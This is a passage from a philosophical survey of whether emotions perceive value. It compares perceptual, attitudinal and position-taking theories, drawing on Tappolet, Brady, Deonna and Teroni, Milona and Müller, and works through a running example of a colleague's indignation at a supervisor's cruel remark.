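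Tappolet traces much of the contrast to the nature of values. A dog is fearsome because of other features, such as sharp teeth and a short temper, so a frightened person can cite those features. This explains why Ana can point to features of the remark, but not how she could be indignant for a bad reason. If she were indignant only because the supervisor came from a rival department, she would deserve criticism, even if his remark was cruel. A constellation similarly depends on the positions of its stars, which someone who sees the Plough can point out, but nobody sees the Plough for a bad reason.

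Another reply is that sense experience can also be criticized. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* mentions Susanna Siegel's view that perception has an "epistemic charge" and can be rational or irrational. Suppose Ben had decided without evidence that the supervisor was a bully, and this belief made the man's ordinary smile look like a sneer. It would be odd if the sneer then gave Ben more support for his opinion. If Siegel is right, emotion and sight differ in degree. The difference is still large, because people ask for reasons for anger every day but hardly ever ask for reasons for seeing a sneer.

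Naar (2023), in *Emotions and the Action Analogy*, suggests that action may be a better model for emotion than perception is. Emotions and actions can both conflict with a person's judgement without contradicting it, and people can have good or bad reasons for both. The same value can also make both appropriate, as when danger makes it appropriate to be afraid and to run away. In the meeting, the cruelty of the remark would make it appropriate for Ana to be indignant and for Ben to object. Nobody thinks that objecting is a way of perceiving cruelty, so indignation needn't be a way of perceiving cruelty just because cruelty makes it appropriate. On this model, an emotion is a response that a value gives us reason to have, and it need not give us access to that value. Visual experiences of colour are different, because a red jacket gives nobody a reason to see it as red.

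Naar doesn't base his case on emotions literally being actions, because people can't choose to become angry with a friend. He also presents his theory as conditional on taking the comparison with action seriously. In *The Emotional Action Analogy*, Chakkour El Onsri (2024) criticises the comparisons with both perception and action, and objects to Naar's that emotions don't feel like things we do. A perceptualist can add that cruelty might be both a reason for Ana's indignation and what her indignation presents to her. But if the cruelty is her reason for being indignant, it seems that she must already be aware of it. This leads towards the view, discussed by Mueller (2021), that emotions respond to value we are already aware of (position-taking).

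The fact that emotions respond to reasons weakens the comparison with sight more than their dependence on a cognitive base does. Emotions might still be perceptions that people can have for reasons, unless those reasons, rather than the emotions themselves, justify evaluative beliefs, as Brady argues they do.

### Brady's argument that emotions stand in for reasons

Tappolet illustrates Brady's point with a woman called Sarah. If someone asks why you find Sarah admirable and you reply that you admire her, they will ask why you admire her. In normal conditions, "I can see it" ends the questioning about a jacket's colour, but "I feel it" doesn't end the questioning about a person's merits. Applied to Ana, the argument runs roughly as follows:

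1. Ana can properly rely on her indignation only if it is itself justified.
2. Facts about the scene justify it, such as the supervisor's aim, the audience and his power over the trainee.
3. The same facts justify the belief that the remark was cruel.
4. So once Ana has these facts, her indignation adds nothing to her justification, and until she has them it is at most a stand-in for them.

Emotions are still important on Brady's account because they hold a person's attention, which prompts her to look for facts that would confirm or undermine the emotion. Ana's indignation might keep her thinking about the remark after the meeting has moved on. She remembers a similar compliment last month, finds out who will write the trainee's assessment, and by evening can explain why the remark was cruel without mentioning how she felt.

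*The Epistemology of Emotional Experience* responds to a related argument that emotions can never be conclusive reasons for evaluative beliefs, because it is always appropriate to ask for the reasons behind an emotion. Tappolet could accept that conclusion, since she claims only that emotions give prima facie justification. But Brady's argument concerns where the justification comes from as well as how strong it is. A smoke alarm gives people some reason to believe there is a fire, but they still want to know whether anything is burning.

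Tappolet also uses a comparison from Adam Pelser. People who cite Sarah's achievements may be like someone who points out of the window to prove that it is raining. They hope the listener will share their experience. The comparison works if the listener needs to feel admiration before the achievements can persuade him. Ben seems to be a counterexample, because he took in the facts about the supervisor, felt nothing, and was persuaded anyway.

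Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, argues that the stand-in objection overlooks the difference between the reasons that exist and the reasons a person possesses. The supervisor's aim is a reason to think the remark cruel whether or not anybody notices it, but it can't justify Ana's belief until she has some grasp of it. People often take in more than they can list. Ana may have registered a pause before the word "courage" and a glance round the table without being able to cite either, and her indignation might be how she possesses those reasons. This seems a good answer for the first few seconds after the remark. But Brady can reply that by evening, when Ana can state the facts, she no longer needs the indignation.

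### Cares and moods

Emotions can depend on a person's plans and mood, whereas colour vision is mostly immune to such influences. In Tappolet's example, a person may fear rain if she intends to go hiking, but not if she wants water for her garden after a drought. Someone in a serene mood is likely to feel less indignation at an offensive remark. But a red jacket looks red to someone whether or not she likes the man wearing it.

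Tappolet replies that expectations and moods affect what we see and hear too, because they direct our attention. Some of the variation in our emotions may also be accurate. Whiting describes being dangerous as posing a threat to our interests, and the same rain can threaten a hiker's interests and serve a gardener's. The hiker's fear and the gardener's hope could then both be accurate.

That defence doesn't work for Ana's indignation, because the remark's cruelty to the trainee doesn't depend on Ana's interests or mood. If good news had put her in a serene mood, she might have missed the cruelty. If she disliked the supervisor, she might have been indignant at a remark that was merely clumsy.

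All this is compatible with indignation presenting wrongs, just as poor light is compatible with eyes presenting colours. But it affects how far we should trust an emotion, particularly when everyone involved has the same interest. If ten colleagues all depend on the supervisor for promotion and none of them feels indignant, their agreement is weak evidence that the remark was harmless. They would be a better check on one another about the colour of his jacket, because what they want has little effect on the colours they see.

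### Whether the feeling itself presents a value

Perceptions present their objects in a particular way, such as by sight or smell. Whiting asks how emotions could present theirs. It can't be through one of the five senses, because people who are blind and deaf can still feel fear, and people with no sense of taste or smell can still feel disgust. Perceptualists usually answer that emotions present their objects through feeling. But Whiting finds no representation of value in these feelings. Fear involves an unpleasant, edgy sensation in the guts and limbs, but he finds that this sensation doesn't represent anything as dangerous, whereas a visual experience of an apple plainly presents an apple.

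If Whiting is right, Ana's jolt of feeling is distinct from her taking the remark to be a wrong. A critic might object that some feelings seem to have content. When a man realises that he built a certain house, his pleasure has a smug quality that seems inseparable from the thought that *he* built it. Whiting answers that the smugness belongs to the combination of the pleasure and the realisation, and that the pleasure alone represents nothing. He also denies that the feeling could have hidden content, because he thinks a conscious feeling, like a pain, is exactly as it appears. He allows that fear may represent danger in the way thunder represents lightning, by being caused by it, but in that sense nearly everything represents something.

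Other philosophers report something different from Whiting when they introspect. Roberts, for instance, holds that in fear a threat appears to us in feeling. Tappolet says the best way to convey what it felt like to be disgusted by a rotting carcass is to describe the carcass and the worms. Whiting accepts that people can misdescribe how their own feelings appear, so his report can't show that theirs are wrong. His treatment of smugness also makes his view hard to test, because he could attribute the content in any proposed counterexample to an accompanying thought.

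Dokic and Lemaire's (2013) objection in *Are emotions perceptions of value?* applies even if Ana's indignation does seem to present a wrong. They argue that how emotions feel is compatible with their evaluative aspect coming from outside the emotion, which they call enrichment. For instance, a twenty-pound note may look more valuable than a five-pound note to someone who uses both, but only because she knows about money. In the same way, Ana's beliefs, habits and past experience could make her felt reaction seem to present the remark as wrong.

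Compatibility alone proves little, since the same feelings are also compatible with the perceptual theory. Dokic and Lemaire therefore try to close off both ways of defending it:

- Perhaps emotions present values that depend on our responses, as colours do on some theories, so that fear presents things as fearsome. Tappolet reports their answer, which is that the comparison with colour shows only that fear presents things as tending to cause fear. Plenty of things cause fear without deserving it.
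- Perhaps emotions present values that don't depend on our responses, such as danger, as an overall pattern in the situation. But then the pattern is independent of the feeling, and it is hard to see what the feeling does to present it.

Tappolet replies that we can see shapes without enrichment, even though shapes are not mere tendencies to cause experiences. So perception can present properties of that kind, and Dokic and Lemaire have refuted only the comparison with colour. This removes a general obstacle, but Tappolet would still need to explain how information about a wrong reaches Ana through her feelings, as we can explain how light carries information about shapes to the eye. She acknowledges a further question about whether evaluative properties can play the causal role that perception seems to require.

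The case of the Dowager Countess, who was indignant at her maid for criticising a doctor, doesn't decide the issue. Her upbringing plausibly made a servant's opinion seem offensive, which seems to fit the enrichment view well. But it might instead have trained her emotions themselves, much as learning a language trains people to hear words where they once heard only noise. If Dokic and Lemaire are right, the perceptual theory is false, even on a more liberal definition of perception. Tappolet accepts that emotions would then, like red flags, only highlight information from elsewhere.

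### Reaching the reasons without emotion

Brady's argument would limit the importance of emotion even if Dokic and Lemaire were wrong. Ana's indignation might present the remark as a wrong, while the lasting justification for her belief came entirely from the supervisor's aim and the trainee's distress. How she learned those facts wouldn't then matter. Ana might learn them because her indignation kept her attention on the remark, but Ben, who learned them by watching the supervisor over several months, would be as justified as she is.

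Naar notes that on the usual perceptual theory, a creature without emotions would be blind to important aspects of the world. On Brady's account, it would lack something that prompts people to look. That could still be a serious loss, since many people who felt nothing would hear a polite compliment and think no more about it. But habit could make up for the loss, as could a colleague who asked whether they had noticed a woman's expression.

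Perceptualists can still resist the claim that the same facts justify both the indignation and the belief. Someone might know everything about the supervisor's aim and the audience without grasping that the supervisor was being cruel, just as Döring's friend can know every detail of a man's behaviour and miss the joke. If grasping the cruelty takes feeling, a subject without feeling would know the facts but wouldn't appreciate them as reasons. But Ben grasped it without feeling indignant on this occasion, though earlier feelings may have helped him do so.

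So Brady's argument supports the conclusion that if a subject reached the reasons without emotion, and understood what they were reasons for, feeling nothing would not make its judgment less justified. The software in the example would meet that condition if it understood the supervisor's aim and the trainee's fear and labelled the remark "cruel" because of them. If it relied on the laughter instead, its label would be poorly supported, but so would the belief of a person who relied on the laughter, however indignant she felt.

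## Emotions as evaluative attitudes

On the perceptual theory, fear of a harmless dog is a mistake because it represents the dog as dangerous. Deonna and Teroni, in *Emotions as Attitudes*, agree that the fear is a mistake but deny that it represents danger. On their attitudinal theory, fear represents the dog, and perhaps its teeth and speed. The fear is related to danger only because it is a particular attitude to the dog, one that is correct if and only if the dog is dangerous.

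### Attitude and content

Suppose Ana believes that the supervisor will apologise, while the trainee only wants him to. Their mental states have the same content, that he will apologise, but their attitudes to it differ. Other people might doubt it, imagine it, or assume it for the sake of argument. A person can also have the same attitude to many contents, as Ana does in believing many other things.

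A mental state's attitude and content together determine how it can succeed or fail. If the supervisor never apologises, Ana's belief that he will is incorrect, whereas the trainee's desire that he will is only unsatisfied. The two states have the same content, so content can't explain this difference. Ana's belief has to be true to be correct because it is a belief, not because it represents its own content as true. Deonna and Teroni (2022), in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, add that putting truth into the content wouldn't produce a belief, since Ana could imagine that it is *true* that he will apologise without believing it.

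Philosophers often list fear, hope and anger beside belief and desire as examples of attitudes. But the main theories of emotion explain every emotion through one or two attitudes that aren't especially emotional, such as judging or perceiving, and rely on content to distinguish fear from anger. Deonna and Teroni think philosophers are too quick to abandon the natural idea that fear and anger are different attitudes, as belief and desire are, rather than the same attitude with different contents.

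They also point out that people can have different emotions about what seems to be the same thing. Sharon's aloofness angers Jennifer but amuses Franz. In another of their examples, Maurice has heard Barbara's excellent joke a hundred times and is no longer amused, though he insists that it is very funny. His attitude to the joke seems to have changed, but not his opinion of it.

Another advantage of an attitudinal theory is that it can allow emotions to get their content from different kinds of cognitive base. People can regret *that* the meat is rotten, which requires a thought, or feel disgust at the rotten meat in front of them, which doesn't. A judgement theory has to hold that every emotion involves a thought. Deonna and Teroni suggest that perceptual theories face the opposite restriction, but this seems unfair to Tappolet, who requires only the evaluative part of an emotion's content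 to be non-conceptual.

### The argument from formal objects

Their main argument concerns formal objects, the properties that make each type of emotion fitting. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief is correct only if its content is true, and a desire only if its content is desirable.
2. These standards apply to every belief and every desire, whatever its content.
3. Beliefs don't have to represent their contents as true, nor desires as desirable. The standards come from the attitudes.
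4. Danger is related to fear, and offensiveness to anger, as truth is related to belief.
5. So danger enters the correctness conditions of fear through the attitude, and doesn't belong in its content.

(The first step treats desires as correct or incorrect as well as satisfied or unsatisfied, which many philosophers dispute. The argument could manage with belief alone.)

In *What kind of evaluative states are emotions?*, Rossi and Tappolet (2018) claim that this argument fails. According to Milona, they accept its point about belief but deny that all formal objects work like truth. A visual experience of red represents redness, and redness also determines whether the experience is correct and distinguishes it from an experience of green. So a property can be both a formal object and part of the content, and danger might be such a property.

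Milona also defends the perceptual theory, but he thinks this reply allows too many formal objects. If experiences of red have redness as their formal object, then experiences of scarlet, of squares and of leftward motion presumably have their own formal objects. We could then no longer identify a kind of attitude by its formal object.

Rossi and Tappolet's example still exposes a gap in the fourth step. Some properties enter correctness conditions through content. Deonna and Teroni accept, for example, that if a state is correct only when the temperature is 32°C, it must represent that temperature, because no attitude could supply such a condition. So they need a reason to think that danger is more like truth than like a temperature. They can point out that danger matters to every fear, as truth matters to every belief. But a perceptual theorist can explain that just as well by saying that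 we call an experience "fear" only if it represents danger.

### Milona's answer for the perceptual theory

Milona develops this explanation by comparing types of emotion with the different senses. Suppose Cassandra hears an ambulance approaching and Benny sees it. In one sense they perceive the same thing, but her experience includes a siren and his includes colours and shapes, so the contents of their experiences only partly overlap. Likewise, Jennifer's anger and Franz's amusement are both about Sharon's aloofness, but the anger also represents it as offensive and the amusement represents it as funny.

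He treats the worn-out joke in the same way. Kunal has seen Melinda's new red car and still believes that it is red once it is out of sight. This doesn't show that his earlier experience failed to represent the car's colour. Similarly, Maurice may have stopped experiencing the joke as funny but still believe that it is.

On this view all emotions involve a single attitude, which they share with sight and hearing. Milona supports this with an argument from the philosopher Jeff Speaks. A person can experience one dog as both brown and barking. That experience is neither purely visual nor purely auditory, since nobody sees a bark or hears brown. Yet someone who has it surely experiences the dog as brown. If a general perceptual attitude covers both features, a separate visual attitude to the colour seems unnecessary. Milona suggests that when someone fears a snarling dog, danger is a further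 feature of the same experience.

He describes this general attitude as representing something *as present*. Both the attitude and the content can then help determine whether an emotion is correct, as Deonna and Teroni want. Fear of a harmless dog is incorrect because it represents danger as present when there is none. Emotions about the past are harder to explain. When a woman is sad about having lost her job, Milona thinks her sadness represents something bad in the present, such as the lack of fulfilling work. This explanation fits her case better than that of someone who is sad about a stranger's unhappy life two centuries ago.

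If the comparison with the senses holds, ordinary talk about emotions doesn't favour either theory. We say that two people feel differently about the same thing, but we also say that one person hears what another sees. Deonna and Teroni therefore need to explain how an attitude could be an evaluation without representing value.

### Felt readiness to act

Deonna and Teroni describe emotions as felt bodily attitudes, taking the idea of action readiness from the psychologist Nico Frijda. In fear, they say, we feel our body ready to forestall something's impact, whether by fleeing, keeping still or striking first. In anger we feel it ready to retaliate, and in shame we feel ready to shrink from other people's sight. In admiration, which is calmer, the object holds and directs our attention.

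This view owes something to William James, but James thought emotions were feelings *of* bodily changes. Deonna and Teroni hold that a frightened person feels her whole body taking a stance towards the dog. Her fear is about the dog, and she is directed at it through her body. They quote Frijda's comparison with pointing. Someone who points at a bird feels herself pointing at it, but if she concentrates on her hand, she may feel only a stretched finger. Likewise, a frightened person who studies her fear closely may feel only tense muscles and a racing heart.

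The readiness is supposed to be an evaluation in the same way that believing is a commitment to truth. Someone who believes a bridge is safe treats it as safe by relying on this in her plans and walking across. Someone who fears a dog treats it as a danger by being ready to deal with it as one. Neither has to think about truth or danger as such, so a sparrow can fear a cat without having a concept of danger. Tappolet's theory also allows this.

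An objection comes from Peter Goldie's claim, which Döring adopts, that fear changes the content of a thought and doesn't merely add a feeling to it. His example was ice that frightened him only after he had slipped on it. Deonna and Teroni accept that fear can give a person new ways of thinking about ice, but those may be effects of the fear. They also accept that the experience is unified, and compare it to a successful mayonnaise, whose separate ingredients nobody can taste separately. This seems a fair reply to the claim that attitude and content are inseparable, but it doesn't show whether the danger belongs to the attitude or the content.

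Another difficulty is that different emotions can produce the same behaviour. A frightened man and an angry man may both attack a dog. Deonna and Teroni answer that we have to look at what organises the behaviour over time. The frightened man attacks as a last resort, to avoid harm. An angry man might turn the other cheek to catch his enemy off guard later. So the theory must include, in addition to postures, a goal that the person experiences as guiding what he is ready to do.

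### Mitchell on the bodily version

Some emotions don't seem to involve much readiness. Mitchell, in *The Bodily-Attitudinal Theory of Emotion*, imagines Fred, who is paralysed from the neck down and whose companions take him to see a stunning view in the Alps. The view plausibly moves him, although he cannot feel his body preparing to explore it. Mitchell adds that people with severe spinal cord injuries can have rich emotional lives.

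A defender might say that Fred can still move his eyes and face, and that his heart may beat faster. Mitchell replies that these may amount to some readiness, but not the right kind. The theory distinguishes admiration from similar states, such as curiosity, by a feeling of the whole body opening up to sustained exploration. A faster heartbeat and a steady gaze don't seem enough to make that distinction. Deonna and Teroni could widen the theory to include a felt readiness of attention, and they suggest something like this themselves. Mitchell thinks this could be fruitful, but the theory would no longer be purely bodily. That would also affect whether a system without a body could have such attitudes.

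Mitchell also asks what kind of awareness of the body the theory involves. It can't be awareness with the body as its object, because the theory would then return to James's view that emotions are feelings of bodily changes. Background awareness, like a writer's faint sense of a chair arm pressing into her side, doesn't seem to fit either. A frightened person's readiness to flee doesn't seem faint, and the writer learns nothing about what she is writing from the pressure of the chair.

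Bodily action is perhaps the best comparison. Someone about to jump over a fence feels her body preparing to jump it. This is a felt stance towards an object, as the theory requires, but she may feel no emotion about the fence and need not experience it as good or bad. So Deonna and Teroni have to explain why readiness is an evaluation in fear but not in jumping. Mitchell acknowledges that every theory has some trouble distinguishing emotions from similar states. But this case is particularly awkward for a theory that uses readiness to explain what makes an emotion evaluative.

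He himself suggests that felt readiness shows up in how the object seems. Drawing on other remarks of Frijda's, he says that in emotion things seem to demand action, for instance "to be removed" or "to be distanced from". This is more than offering a possibility for action, as a door handle does. In the meeting example, Ana's readiness to object would consist partly in the remark's seeming to call for an objection. On this account, the readiness belongs at least partly to the content of the emotion, which helps the perceptual theory. But something can seem to demand action without seeming to involve a wrong, as a ringing phone does.

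### Why readiness would answer to danger

The example of the fence raises a more general problem. Rossi and Tappolet argue that the main argument for the attitudinal theory is not a good one and that the theory faces a dilemma. Deonna and Teroni count them among the critics who think that emotions can have the right correctness conditions only by representing value, whatever emotional attitudes are like.

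One way to develop this criticism is to ask how to describe the readiness in fear. If it is simply a readiness to get away from the dog, it resembles a desire to get away, which can go unsatisfied but isn't incorrect when the dog is harmless. If it is instead a readiness to get away from the dog *as something dangerous*, fear has the right correctness condition, but it seems to represent danger after all.

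Deonna and Teroni's later defence can serve as a reply to this problem. They argue that beliefs are answerable to truth partly because they respond to evidence for and against what a person believes. If a belief were only a habit of treating something as settled, formed regardless of the evidence, it would be hard to see why it had to be true. Similarly, mere hostility isn't yet an evaluation. The hostility in anger is a way of treating something as an offence because it responds to evidence that somebody has given offence.

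Deonna and Teroni accept that whether offensiveness is the standard for hostility depends on psychological facts. Suppose researchers found that in some cultures only strategic considerations made people hostile, in others only moral ones, and in a few only offences. Hostility would then be too variable to have offensiveness as its standard. Deonna and Teroni think the actual evidence is favourable, and cite appraisal theory, a leading approach in psychology, on which emotions depend on how people evaluate events. Such evidence would support their account of correctness, but it wouldn't favour their theory over the perceptual theory, because perceptual theorists also expect anger to follow offences.

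According to Deonna and Teroni, Rossi and Tappolet object that such an appeal to evidence confuses justification with correctness. An emotion can certainly be justified without being correct. If a reliable friend mistakenly tells a woman that a distant relative has died, her sadness is justified but incorrect, because the relative is alive. Deonna and Teroni answer that they are explaining why sadness has loss as its standard in the first place, not defining correctness as a good response to evidence. Likewise, a belief that follows the evidence perfectly can be false, but it is still the kind of state that ought to be true. This answers the objection as they report it.

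Recalcitrant emotions look harder to accommodate. A man's fear of a tiny spider doesn't respond to his evidence that the spider is harmless, yet the theory has to count it as incorrect. The best reply is probably that fear in general is sensitive to evidence, even though not every episode of it is. Some people hold beliefs against all the evidence, and we still call those beliefs false. But fears resist evidence much more often than beliefs do, so the comparison supports a weaker conclusion about fear.

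### Awareness of value

Müller (2017), in *How (Not) to Think of Emotions as Evaluative Attitudes*, is sympathetic to the idea that emotions evaluate through the attitude, but he denies that they make us aware of value. His denial applies to the earlier version of Deonna and Teroni's theory, which holds that feeling ready to forestall a dog's attack is a way of experiencing the dog as dangerous.

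Part of Müller's argument starts from the objection, which Deonna and Teroni share, that people have reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. He observes that emotions differ in the same way from noticing, detecting and discovering. If Sam is angry about Sally's remark, we can ask what his reason is for being angry. If he has only *noticed* that the remark was offensive, we can ask how he noticed, but not for what reason. So if the contrast shows that emotions aren't perceptions, it also shows that they aren't any other way of becoming aware of value.

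A perceptual theorist can still reply, as Milona does, that emotions strictly speaking have no reasons. Milona points out that Deonna and Teroni would find this awkward to accept, since their objection relies on emotions having reasons.

Müller's other argument is more direct. It sounds incoherent to say that Sam is angry about Sally's remark, but not because it seems even remotely offensive to him. Müller takes this to show that how the remark seems to Sam is his reason for being angry. If so, the remark must seem offensive before he gets angry, and his anger can't be what first makes him aware of its offensiveness. Müller recognises another reading, on which the anger itself is the remark's seeming offensive. That reading is compatible with the perceptual theory and also makes the sentence incoherent, so its incoherence alone doesn't show which reading is right. Müller rejects the second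 reading because he thinks that describing an emotion already implies that the person feels it in light of something. He holds that in having an emotion, we acknowledge a value we are already aware of.

Milona reaches a similar conclusion about the bodily version. Deonna and Teroni deny that feeling afraid is merely a sign of danger in the way smoke is a sign of fire. But if a frightened person attends to her fear and finds only her body tensing, it is unclear how danger was manifest to her. Milona doesn't think the example of pointing helps. Someone who attends to the whole experience of pointing feels not only her finger stretching but also that she is indicating something. If fear were similar, attending to it should reveal something evaluative as well as muscle tension. Milona thinks an attitudinalist who wants values to be manifest in emotion should say that fear *represents-as-dangerous*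 and that this is part of how the attitude feels, an idea he borrows from Uriah Kriegel's work on moods. Such a theory would still be attitudinal, but it would no longer explain evaluation through the body.

By 2022 Deonna and Teroni had conceded much of this. They describe the evaluative aspect of an emotion as a form of engagement with something rather than receptivity to it. They also admit that if emotions respond to evidence of value, people must represent value in some way before they have the emotion. This may take very little. Someone might count as representing an offence simply by being aware that a man has deliberately stepped on her foot, because in the circumstances that is what the offence consists in. But then an emotion can justify an evaluative belief only by passing on justification from the evidence that produced the emotion, whereas perceptual theorists want emotions to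 give people justification they didn't already have.

In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin (2025) takes the theory further from perception by denying that emotions are representational states at all. The paper describes them as ways of engaging with things that express our cares and commitments.

### The two theories in the meeting

On both theories, Ana is in a state that is correct only if the remark was a wrong, and Ben is not, although he believes the same thing about the remark. Both also allow that her indignation, like the Dowager Countess's, could be mistaken, so we can't use mistaken emotions to decide which theory is true.

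The theories disagree about what Ana's indignation adds to her grasp of the scene. On the perceptual theory, her indignation presents the remark to her as a wrong. If she then judges that it was cruel, the perceptual theorist can say she learned this from her indignation. On Deonna and Teroni's later account, part of her grasp of the scene already represents the wrong, and she feels herself turn against the remark in response. They would say she had grounds for her judgment before she felt anything.

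The attitudinal theory also explains less about what makes Ana's state specifically moral. Deonna and Teroni used to hold that each type of emotion is a distinct attitude. They now expect attitudes to distinguish only broad families, with hostile engagement covering the irritating, the infuriating and the unjust. Finer differences come from something else, perhaps the concepts people apply. So Ana's bodily stance might show that she is treating the remark as some kind of offence, while the idea that it was a moral wrong came from her understanding. Drummond's observation that the body straightens in indignation but contracts in anger might justify giving indignation its own stance, though posture alone would be weak evidence for that.

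Introspection is unlikely to settle the disagreement. When attending to their fear, perceptual theorists report danger, Deonna and Teroni report a readiness to act, and Whiting reports only an edgy sensation. Studies of people with spinal cord injuries could provide stronger evidence, but only against the bodily version of the attitudinal theory. If people with almost no bodily feedback turned out to feel every type of emotion as others do, emotions couldn't consist in felt readiness of the whole body, though they might still be attitudes of some other kind.

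A more useful test would examine what people can recognise when they feel nothing. Suppose researchers could reliably prevent indignation without affecting attention or understanding. If people still picked out cruel remarks in unfamiliar settings, that would suggest they could represent the wrong without the emotion, as the later attitudinal theory requires. If they could report the aim, the audience and the fear but no longer saw anything wrong, that would support the perceptual theory. The test would be hard to run because emotions direct attention, and people who had learned about cruelty through feeling might no longer need the feeling to recognise it.

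## Whether emotions detect value or respond to value already detected

Suppose Ana is right to be indignant at the supervisor's remark. Defenders of value receptivity think she discovered that it was a wrong by becoming indignant, because they hold that emotional feeling is a way of apprehending value. Defenders of position-taking think she became indignant because she had already grasped that it was a wrong. They hold that an emotion is a stand for or against something whose value the person is aware of.

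Value receptivity links each type of emotion to its formal object. On this view, a person who fears something in favourable conditions thereby becomes aware that it is dangerous. Being aware of danger, like perceiving it, requires the danger to be real, so the restriction to favourable conditions allows for mistaken fears. Fear must supply this awareness itself, which is a stronger claim than Brady's view that fear makes someone look for danger. Perceptual theorists usually accept value receptivity, but someone could also accept it while holding that emotions make us aware of value in a way unlike perception, as Deonna and Teroni once did.

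### The argument that emotions come too late

In *Emotion as Position-Taking*, Mueller (2017) argues that value receptivity can't be true. (Mueller, also spelled Müller, is the critic who denied that emotional attitudes make us aware of value.) He asks us to imagine looking at a landscape where red roofs, dark trees and a mountain are presented to us. Then joy wells up, and we feel it *towards* the scene. Dietrich von Hildebrand, an early phenomenologist, wrote that in perception the object "speaks and we listen", whereas in joy we are the ones who speak.

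This is only a metaphor. The argument itself builds on his point that Sam can't be angry about Sally's remark unless it seems offensive to him, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. If Maria fears a motorbike, her reason is that it appears dangerous to her.
2. So it must appear dangerous to her before she is afraid.
3. If this appearance makes her aware of a real danger, her fear can't apprehend that danger, because she has already apprehended it. If the appearance is false, there is no danger to apprehend.
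4. So her fear doesn't apprehend danger in either case.

(He deals elsewhere with appearances that are accurate only by luck.) If value receptivity is true, Maria's fear must both make her aware of the danger and be her response to it. He thinks no emotion can do both.

The argument depends on a particular sense of "response". *In Defence of the Content-Priority View of Emotion* (Müller, 2021) contrasts a chess player moving her queen in response to her opponent's moving a pawn with skin burning in response to sunlight. Only the chess player has to know about what she is responding to. If emotions were responses only in the way sunburn is, people could respond to a value without first being aware of it.

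Even if emotions are responses to reasons, the third step does not follow. Someone who has heard a dog can then see it, and so apprehend the same dog twice. Ana might likewise notice the wrong in the remark and apprehend it again, perhaps more fully, through her indignation. This would still be a large concession, because her indignation would no longer be how she first found out about the wrong.

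### Whether the reason for an emotion has to be a value

Maria might say she fears a dog because it is aggressive and has sharp teeth. If those features were her whole reason, she would need to be aware only of them before feeling afraid, and her fear could still be what first made her aware of the danger. Müller replies that the same features could make someone who relied on the dog to guard her house content. So they can be reasons for fear only because they make the dog dangerous, and Maria must take them to make it dangerous if they are *her* reasons for being afraid.

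Massin (2021), in *The reactive theory of emotions*, adds two arguments for the same conclusion. The first is that people rarely know enough non-evaluative facts to justify their emotions. Sharp teeth don't make a lion dangerous if it is behind bars or about to die of a heart attack. A visitor who fears a lion hasn't checked for such facts, but her fear may be justified because the lion appears dangerous. The second resembles the point about Sam. It would be odd for a man to say he is angry because someone stole his bike, and then add that stealing it wasn't wrong.

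The lion example shows less than Massin wants, because a visitor can have good but incomplete grounds for fear, just as she can have good grounds for expecting rain without knowing everything about the weather. The stolen bike example shows no more than the example of Sam's anger did, since a perceptual theorist can say that being angry *is* the man's way of taking the theft to be wrong.

Massin replies that nothing explains itself, so if fearing a lion just is experiencing it as dangerous, the visitor can't fear it *because* she experiences it as dangerous. This seems right, but it leaves open whether she fears the lion because it is dangerous or because of its teeth, its roar and the open gate.

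### Emotions as taking a position

Mueller also has to explain what an emotion does if it doesn't apprehend value. His answer begins with concerns, which include desires, needs, attachments and the things a person values. Suppose someone has left treasured photographs on the porch and learns that a storm is coming. The storm threatens something she cares about, and she has to recognise the threat before she can respond to it with fear.

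Her fear is then the felt frustration of her concern for the photographs. This frustration is a psychological event, distinct from the fact that the storm threatens them. If the storm threatened the photographs without her knowing, she would not feel this frustration. She could also feel it if she only thought a storm was coming.

Someone might object that her fear would then at least make her aware of her own frustration. Mueller answers that feeling frustrated is feeling a certain way, not perceiving a frustration. On his account, emotions are positions because feeling good or bad towards something is a way of finding it agreeable or disagreeable. Ana's indignation is her felt disapproval of a remark that conflicts with her concern for decent treatment. Deonna and Teroni also describe emotions as stances, but explain them by readiness to act, whereas Mueller explains them by pleasure and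 displeasure.

This is a problem for his view if some emotions are neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and surprise is the usual example. He replies that surprise isn't an emotion, because people can be surprised by things that don't matter to them. Unrequited love poses a different problem, because it seems to be a favourable stance that is painful. He says it is two emotions, a pleasant love and a painful disappointment, which would explain why the experience is bittersweet.

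Moral emotions raise a harder problem. Mueller treats the value a person responds to as something's relevance to her concerns, but the remark would have been cruel even if Ana hadn't cared about the trainee. Von Hildebrand held that people often respond to values that don't depend on their concerns. Mueller replies that someone who admires excellence is still responding to it as an instance of something she values. That may explain why Ana responds to cruelty and an indifferent colleague doesn't. But if Ana grasps only that the remark conflicts with her concerns before she feels the emotion, she hasn't yet grasped that it was cruel.

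### De Sousa on timing

Ronald de Sousa (2022), in *Who Needs Values When We Have Valuing?*, objects that the argument against value receptivity begs questions about the timing of perceptual events. One way to develop this objection is to consider someone watching a bird in flight. Her eyes move in response to where she sees the bird, and moving them lets her keep seeing it, so she starts to respond before she has finished seeing it. Ana's indignation might also take a few seconds, as she gradually grasps the wrong and turns against the remark at the same time.

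A defender of position-taking can reply that even if the two processes overlap, Ana responds at each moment only to what she has already grasped. But then it is unclear why her grasp of the wrong couldn't be part of her indignation. Drummond and Anthony Steinbock treat the feeling of value as one part of an emotional experience. If they are right, one part of Ana's indignation could apprehend the wrong and another could respond to it. This would preserve a version of value receptivity, much as parthood perceptualism preserves a version of the perceptual theory.

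De Sousa thinks the formal objects of emotions are natural properties that justify particular responses, and that values exist only through a social process of combining and negotiating individuals' attitudes. On that view, the remark had no independent value for Ana to detect, either before or through her indignation.

### Grief and the recognition of loss

The philosopher Rick Furtak replies that people register value only through emotional reactions. They can know a fact without feeling what it means to them, and he thinks recognising the loss of someone you love is the same thing as grieving.

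Suppose a widower calmly arranges his wife's funeral and writes a moving account of everything she did for him. A week later he lays two places for dinner and breaks down. We would naturally say that he has only now taken in his loss. If so, his grief isn't a response to a loss he had already recognized, because however well informed he was before, he hadn't yet recognized it.

The example can also support the opposite view. Perhaps the second plate made his loss vivid and he grieved in response. Since the two happened within a second or so, he probably couldn't tell which came first. Furtak's claim also seems too strong if "recognise" has its ordinary meaning. The widower knew during that first week that he had lost something irreplaceable. He may have lacked only a fuller appreciation of its value.

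### Mitchell's search for the earlier awareness

If people are aware of a value before they feel an emotion, it should be possible to say what kind of awareness this is. Mitchell (2019), in *Pre-Emotional Awareness and the Content-Priority View*, considers the available suggestions and finds problems with all of them. ("Content-priority view" is his name for the claim that emotions respond to an earlier awareness of value.)

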